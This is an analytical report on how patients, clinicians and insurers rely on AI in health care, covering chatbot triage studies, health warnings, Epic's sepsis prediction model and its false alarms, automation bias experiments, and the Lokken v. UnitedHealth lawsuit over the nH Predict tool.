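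The 52% comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is developing. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, against 3.3% otherwise.

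Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test forced the product to answer with a single letter and barred it from asking questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six other recent models. The models under-triaged the emergencies in 17% of responses with the original instructions and in 50% when they could answer a patient-style message in their own words. But all the under-triaged answers behind the 50% figure told the patient to get care the same day, which the four-level scale counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 trials when it had to give a letter, and recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

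ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they could not retest it. Still, their results make the 52% a poor estimate of how often health chatbots miss emergencies. But in 60% of the free-text answers on the emergencies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A patient who cannot judge her own breathing may get this step wrong, and neither test included patients.

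Google's experimental chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 real patients before urgent primary care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025, as TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases. AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history, so patients did not have to work out what was relevant. But the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). All 98 patients also saw a doctor afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about people who rely on the chatbot alone.

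### Following a wrong answer and putting off care

Users can come to harm by doing exactly what a chatbot suggests, as well as by leaving out a symptom or overlooking a right answer. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He had studied nutrition at college, but that did not protect him. Illingworth put the same question to four chatbots in October 2026 and none repeated the mistake, although he thought their answers left things out.

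It is harder to measure how often people put off care because of a chatbot. TechTarget cites a KFF survey from March 2026 in which 42% of people who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. In a separate survey of 1,250 insured adults, 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without consulting a doctor first. Neither figure measures harm, since many health questions don't need a doctor. In the Bean trial, both the chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with no significant difference between them. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that chatbots delay care more than a web search does.

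### Why users cannot judge the answers

An LLM learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and it can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so its fluency is very weak evidence of accuracy. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as often fragmented and inconsistent, whereas a chatbot combines it into one coherent answer that fits the user's details. Inconsistent search results are tiresome to read, but the reader can see from them that the question may be open.

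A chatbot can also give a coherent answer about a condition that does not exist. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and put fake studies of it online, with a line stating that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks chatbots were presenting the condition as real to users who described their symptoms, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*.

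Laypeople notice some errors in chatbot health advice. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment with advice on various symptoms, participants often recognised inaccurate advice as wrong and trusted it significantly less than accurate advice. However, they tended to see the chatbot as confident whether the researchers had worded its answer confidently or tentatively, so hedging may not convey uncertainty to users.

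Using a chatbot does not quickly teach people how reliable it is. Suppose it gives bad advice one time in ten. About 35% of people who consult it ten times (0.9¹⁰) will get ten good answers in a row, and may decide that it is never wrong. People may also fail to recognise a bad answer, because most minor complaints clear up whatever they do. If 95 of 100 headaches pass on their own, a chatbot that told all 100 people to rest would seem right to 95 of them, even if it could not recognise the other five. Someone who ignores good advice and recovers anyway may wrongly conclude that the advice was bad. A lender can count defaults across thousands of loans, but a chatbot user sees one outcome and never finds out what would have happened if she had done something else.

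In the Bean trial, people who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do, yet they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

The provider can store the conversations and could in principle work out an error rate, but it rarely learns what happened to the patient. A doctor may see what happened without knowing that the patient used a chatbot. TechTarget also cites data from the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, in which 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI.

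### What people lose by ignoring good advice

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how accurately people, LLMs and symptom-checker apps decide where to seek care. LLMs were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. If the midpoints of these ranges were typical, people who always relied on their own judgment would choose wrongly about 12 more times in 100 than people who always followed the chatbot. Accuracy among symptom-checker apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, so users would be right to distrust some apps but not others.

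The loss also depends on what other help the person has. Someone who ignores a chatbot that is right 67 times in 100 loses nothing if she instead phones a nurse who is right 90 times, but loses the full 12 if she has no nurse to phone. This is a best case for the chatbot because it assumes that the user describes her symptoms as completely as the researchers do, which participants in the Bean trial did not.

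People report distrust of AI in health care. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, cites experiments in which participants were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. They also trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, if they read that the physician used AI to help with diagnosis. The 3,915 respondents in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) saw automated decisions in health care as more risky than helpful or fair, and rarely used chatbots for health information. But these attitudes and intentions may not match what people do, as Everett and colleagues' study of moral advisers showed. Interviews in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), suggest that people use the tool to gather information and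 make the final decision themselves.

False alarms give users good reason to distrust advice. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared a cautious app's ratings of 2,274 walk-in patients at an emergency department with those of the professional staff. The app rated only 6.3% of patients as less urgent than the staff did, but 51.1% as more urgent. An unnecessary trip is a nuisance for someone who lives near a free clinic, but it can cost someone who doesn't a day's wages. After two or three such trips, that person may start ignoring the advice, as the operators described by Parasuraman and Riley ignored their alarms.

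A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that patients turn to chatbots more because they cannot get care than because they prefer the technology, according to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). Their alternative may be no advice at all. The Bean trial cannot show how much a chatbot helps these patients, because its control group had the NHS website. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes only four studies, all from high-income countries and none of a tool that used machine learning. The argument for using chatbots where doctors are scarce is plausible, but it still depends mainly on how bad the alternative is.

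### Which users are most exposed

The clearest measured difference is between people who understand AI well and people who don't. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 American adults as part of an experiment on warnings. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, people who understood LLMs less well trusted them more for health information and were more confident about when to rely on them. The survey measured this understanding with only two questions. In *But it sounded confident*, trust was slightly higher among people who rated their own health literacy as low and among those who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice. Age and gender made no measurable difference.

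Neither experiment counted bad decisions about real symptoms, so neither shows that higher trust led to more harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared errors in written cases and found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher.

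Less evidence exists on how language affects the advice. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports that the model persistently underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs when the researchers wrote to it in Japanese. They did not run the test in English, so the audit cannot show whether Japanese speakers get worse advice than English speakers.

### What warnings change

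General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a short warning that AI can make mistakes. Health tools give fuller warnings. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial tool in the Google Health App carried a notice telling users that no professional had checked its output, that they should not treat it as medical advice, and that they should call emergency services in an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use consumer health products for triage even when a disclaimer says the products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Such notices leave users to check the output, although they are usually the people least able to do so.

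The answers often contain warnings, but not consistently. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Of these answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included that statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. A user who switches chatbots could easily take a missing disclaimer as a sign of better advice.

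ChatGPT Health also has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who described suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same patient added normal laboratory results. In further tests, it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Anyone reassured by the banner's absence could be badly misled.

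Warnings may also fail because people miss or misread them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, some participants overlooked the disclaimers. Others took a disclaimer on AI-generated content as a sign that the system was honest, and trusted it more. In *But it sounded confident*, the effect of disclaimers on whether people wanted a second opinion varied with the symptoms.

Zhou and colleagues tested a more thorough warning. 116 people saw only the standard line, while 384 first worked through a series of cards that each explained a risk and gave an example conversation in which a chatbot answered inappropriately. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the first group and 2.73 in the second, and it fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health. Explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a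 web search for medical questions, though not for companionship. Since everyone saw at least the standard line, the experiment cannot show whether that line has any effect.

The cards did not significantly change people's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with them and 3.97 without. Confidence was higher with the cards among participants who already knew more about AI, and lower among those who least liked analytical thinking. Participants did not have to accept or reject advice about their own symptoms, so it is unknown whether the cards would lead to better decisions. People who become warier of every answer will reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

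## Hospitals: a sepsis alert bought from a vendor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Doctors can treat it but often don't recognize it in time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released an automatic warning called the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

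Epic is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctors and nurses are professional users. The patient is an affected person and never consults the system, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about a headache.

### What hospitals knew when they switched it on

The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Each hospital set the minimum score that triggered an alert. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and combines the results into one estimate of risk. Epic said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Hospitals therefore faced less secrecy than CK did over her credit score.

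But a formula doesn't show how often the alert will be right about a particular hospital's patients. Buyers had Epic's own results for that. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports these as an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, measured at three sites. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

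Hospitals had reasons to switch the alert on without testing it. It came with software they already used, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital that expected 0.76 to 0.83 on its own wards was relying on a figure from elsewhere that the vendor used to sell the alert.

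### The Michigan test of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the first version's scores with patients' outcomes at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7% of hospitalisations. The scores had an AUROC of 0.63. Set to go off at a score of 6, the alert flagged 18% of hospitalised patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis.

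For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the results come to roughly the following, rounded so that the rows and columns add up.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis (22 of 181), and a patient without one had a 5% chance (44 of 819). The average was 7%, so the absence of an alert gave a nurse only weak evidence that a patient was safe.

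MedCity News reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, but that figure is the model's AUROC, which does not measure the share of patients classified correctly. At this setting, the alert was correct for 797 of the 1,000 patients (22 with sepsis and 775 without), or roughly 80%. An alert that never went off would have been correct for 934 of them but missed every case of sepsis. When a condition is rare, the numbers of missed cases and false alarms are therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

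The alert is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about five per 1,000 hospitalisations. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes, which are an unreliable record of who had sepsis because hospitals bill for it in different ways. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

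The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score, and an alert at 12:15 looks like a success even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Dutta and colleagues report that performance in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

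Epic disputed the 2021 results. It told Healthcare IT News that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

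The threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms but added to the 44 missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fair, since early treatment may have saved some of them, but Epic leaves out the other alerts staff would have had to answer.

Epic's objection about definitions, made in correspondence quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, has more merit. According to Dutta and colleagues, one outside study found an AUROC of 0.83, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, much as Epic had. The same study found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues consider that result open to serious bias, because staff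 who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 hospital stays, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The nine hospitals in one of these studies used the same formula, but it performed worse in those with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

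### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ damage. Epic also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls a major shift.

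*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this version so far. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to their own data. The new version predicted better than the first at the same sites, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But it combines many small decision trees, so its workings are harder to follow than a list of weights.

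To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their results into approximate numbers per 1,000 visits.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | Patients flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | 190 | 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | 150 | 110 |
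| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 80 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | 50 | 40 |

The false-alarm problem is smaller but remains. Even at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The table counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

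The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores in that hour are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second. The 2021 results are still relevant to patients of the first group but out of date for the second.

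### Why staff stop responding

Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, told an interviewer about a patient with a lung disease who was short of breath and had a fast heartbeat. The system flagged the patient for possible sepsis two or three times a day. According to MedCity News, Habib thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient. Researchers call the loss of attention caused by repeated warnings alert fatigue.

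The Michigan figures explain why it develops. If, for illustration, each check takes ten minutes, 181 alerts take about 30 hours, or more than six hours for each of the five patients whom doctors had not treated in time. A hospital might reasonably think it worth six hours of work to treat one case of sepsis earlier, but the nurse who does the checks sees 37 alerts that achieve nothing for every one that does.

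Ignoring the alerts is still under-trust, because a one-in-eight chance of a deadly condition deserves a brief look. But the staff distrust the alerts for the same rational reason that Parasuraman and Riley's operators distrusted theirs, and telling them to be more vigilant would do little to change that. The hospital chose the threshold and could have measured how many false alarms it would produce. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

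So hospital managers and ward staff can make opposite mistakes about the same product. Managers who see only the AUROC may believe the alert is protecting patients, while staff have stopped looking at it. The hospital bears the resulting losses in staff time and late treatment, unless its contract shifts some of them to the vendor.

### What the patient can find out

The alert appears on a clinician's screen, where the patient usually doesn't see it. A patient who receives antibiotics because of a false alarm will probably take them for ordinary care. A patient who is treated late will see only the delay, and can't tell whether the alert never went off or a nurse dismissed it. Someone whose insurer stops paying for care after a prediction at least gets a notice, and so knows there is something to dispute.

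Patel and colleagues write that false alarms can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and to avoidable transfers to intensive care. A missed case can be far worse. Like the chatbot user, the patient sees only one outcome, and she may have been too ill to remember much of it.

The hospital can see the cases its alert missed more easily than the lender could see the good borrowers it refused, because patients without an alert stay on the ward and those who later develop sepsis appear in the records. But when researchers apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records, they count a patient as a case only if a clinician ordered antibiotics and took a culture, so a case that nobody recognised does not count as a miss. A doctor who responds to an alert by ordering both may also turn the patient into a recorded case, which helps to confirm the alert. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues found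 no change in sepsis rates after the new model replaced the old, so this effect was probably small there.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In experiments, clinicians usually rely too much on AI, whereas the sepsis alert led them to rely on it too little. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states nine written cases each of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They answered the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see all of an AI model's predictions or to have the harmful ones withheld.

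On the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. But the result fits an earlier randomised study in which, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

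Withholding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when a message deferring to the clinician replaced the prediction, people left conditions untreated more often than they had without AI. They may have read the message as a negative prediction, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative. The experiment did not test the sepsis alert, but ward staff who expect a warning could similarly leave sepsis untreated when none appears.

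Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

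Real products may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists who had been right without AI switched to the model's wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all readings, but one in ten of those where the model was wrong. The 0.2% is reassuring about this model, but the one-in-ten rate is a better guide to what would happen with a worse one.

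*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that people overturned their own correct judgments after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make them harm performance more.

The findings from the experiments and the wards don't necessarily conflict. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and had no chance to learn how often the system would fail. Hospital staff saw seven false alarms for every true one, day after day. In both settings, people adjusted to the cases they had seen, and those cases misled them about the next one.

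### Doctors who gain little from good advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

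The doctors did not get what the model could have given them. They may have rejected good suggestions (under-trust) or asked questions that didn't elicit any, as many members of the public did in the Bean trial. We can't tell which from the scores. As in that trial, the model also had the advantage of complete written cases.

More recent results are better. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

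### What it takes to test an alert locally

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system with nine hospitals in the study, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues describe how much work this took. Staff first matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained it on about 250,000 patient visits. From March to August 2024, the model ran silently, producing scores every 15 minutes that clinicians could not see, so the scores could not influence treatment. The team then compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494 visits and checked a sample of 35 records by hand.

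They also had to decide what counts as sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on the federal quality measure, and 0.85 under one for public health monitoring. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Of the flagged patients, 11% had sepsis, and this share did not exceed half at any threshold.

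A hospital can't skip this work by copying another's settings. The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more of its patients with sepsis.

Small hospitals have too few patients to train a sepsis model quickly or test one precisely, and money alone would not solve this. Two of the Massachusetts hospitals were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 11,215 visits during the test and 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 20 years to collect 250,000 visits for training. In a test of the same length, it would see about 50 cases. If the model caught 30 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 47% to 73%. Sepsis was also rarer in these hospitals, so a larger share of alerts would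 be false even if the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it equally well.

Belonging to a large system solves part of this problem, because the two hospitals could use a model trained on patients from the whole system. Independent hospitals could pool their records, though they would need to agree on a definition and find staff able to do the analysis. A large enough hospital can manage alone. MetroHealth, which serves many poorer patients in Cleveland, contributed 103,818 visits to the 2026 validation.

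Hospitals that still run the first version can test it more cheaply. Wong and colleagues' 2021 study used scores that Michigan had already recorded, so it needed no new equipment or silent trial. A hospital with a capable analyst could repeat the study on last year's patients to find out how many cases its own alert missed.

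## Health insurance: a prediction used to end payment for care

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the company told him that more days there were "not medically necessary", although he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy and his therapist's notes still recorded paralysis and weakness. He lost his appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died in July 2023.

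His estate is one of eight plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. All eight cases involve Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let a predictive tool called nH Predict make decisions that the company had promised to leave to doctors and clinical staff. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true. Lokken knew that the decision had gone against him, but he could not tell whether a prediction had influenced it.

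### What nH Predict estimates

The tool comes from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020 that manages care after a hospital stay. The provider and the deployer therefore belong to the same group, so UnitedHealth cannot blame a vendor's secrecy for what it does not know about the tool.

The plaintiffs say nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the tool also estimates how much function a patient will regain, what help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

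Records of past stays are an imperfect guide to need, because how long patients stayed depended partly on how long someone was willing to pay. If the estimate is something like the median stay of similar patients, about half of those patients stayed longer.

### How closely staff followed it

The plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Both allegations come from reporting by STAT. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so such a target would make sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator who let one patient stay longer would then need other patients to have shorter stays. The company denies both allegations in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

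According to the company's memorandum, nH Predict is not used to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors and decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. Coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home, and to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay.

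The tool's estimate could end payment sooner by influencing when a case is reviewed, even if the doctor who ends payment never sees the estimate. Suppose the tool estimates 17 days for a patient who needs 30. A coordinator who follows the estimate might review her case on day 15 and send it to a medical director if the records leave room for doubt. If the estimate had been 30 days, the question might not have come up until day 28. The company says coordinators use their own clinical judgment to schedule reviews, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments in any case.

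In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU relied on evidence of how often banks refused people with low scores. Similar evidence would help here, because the company's account of individual review would be harder to believe if payment usually ended close to the predicted date and medical directors rarely approved the cases coordinators sent them.

### What the 2025 ruling left to decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the Medicare Act displaces state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards already cover. Three of the dismissed claims were brought under Oregon, Minnesota and California laws that essentially require insurers to assess each insurance claim promptly, individually and by reasonable standards. Federal rules already require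 Medicare Advantage plans to consider a patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without judging whether any refusal was medically sound. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose based on who really made the decisions, regardless of how accurate nH Predict was.

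The ruling could also limit how states regulate AI in coverage decisions. The act leaves in place only state licensing laws and rules on insurers' solvency, so a state law governing how Medicare Advantage plans use AI could fail for the same reason as the three dismissed claims. The clause applies only to Medicare plans, so states have more freedom to regulate other insurance.

Federal rules have since become stricter. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) describes a 2023 rule on prior authorisation, the approval an insurer must give before it will pay for a service. Plans may use it only to confirm a diagnosis or check that a service is medically necessary, and may not be more restrictive than traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly. A 2024 rule gives insurers less time to decide and requires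 them to publish their denial rates. But those rates combine all medical services, so someone choosing a plan cannot see how often it refuses nursing care.

### The evidence the plaintiffs can obtain

UnitedHealth asked the US District Court for the District of Minnesota to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. Its *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, along with records of how the company paid, evaluated and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The case may therefore reveal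 how staff used the predictions but not why the model made them.

The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the management of patients' care at the same time, the increase might have come from new managers or policies as well as from the predictions.

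In August 2026 the two sides were disputing how to measure the plaintiffs' losses. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were meant to buy a review they did not receive. On this theory they would not need to show which refusals were medically wrong. As of 4 September the court had not decided whether to certify the case as a class action, which would let the eight plaintiffs represent other customers.

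### What happens to 1,000 denials

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate because, they allege "upon information and belief", more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. The company denies this and says the figure seems to describe the wider Medicare Advantage market. The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covers insurance sold under the Affordable Care Act, a different market.

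KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage are less extreme. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for prior authorisation, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. These figures cover every kind of service, so the rates for nursing-home stays may differ.

The table shows what each pair of rates would mean for 1,000 denials if appeals always reached the right answer. It gives results under three assumptions about the denials nobody appeals.

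| Assumed rates | Appeals | Reversals | Denials nobody appeals | Wrong denials that stand if 20% of those are wrong | If 40% are wrong | If as many are wrong as among appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: 11.5% appealed, 80.7% reversed | 115 | 93 | 885 | 177 | 354 | 714 |
| Plaintiffs: 0.2% appealed, 90% reversed | 2 | 2 | 998 | 200 | 399 | 898 |

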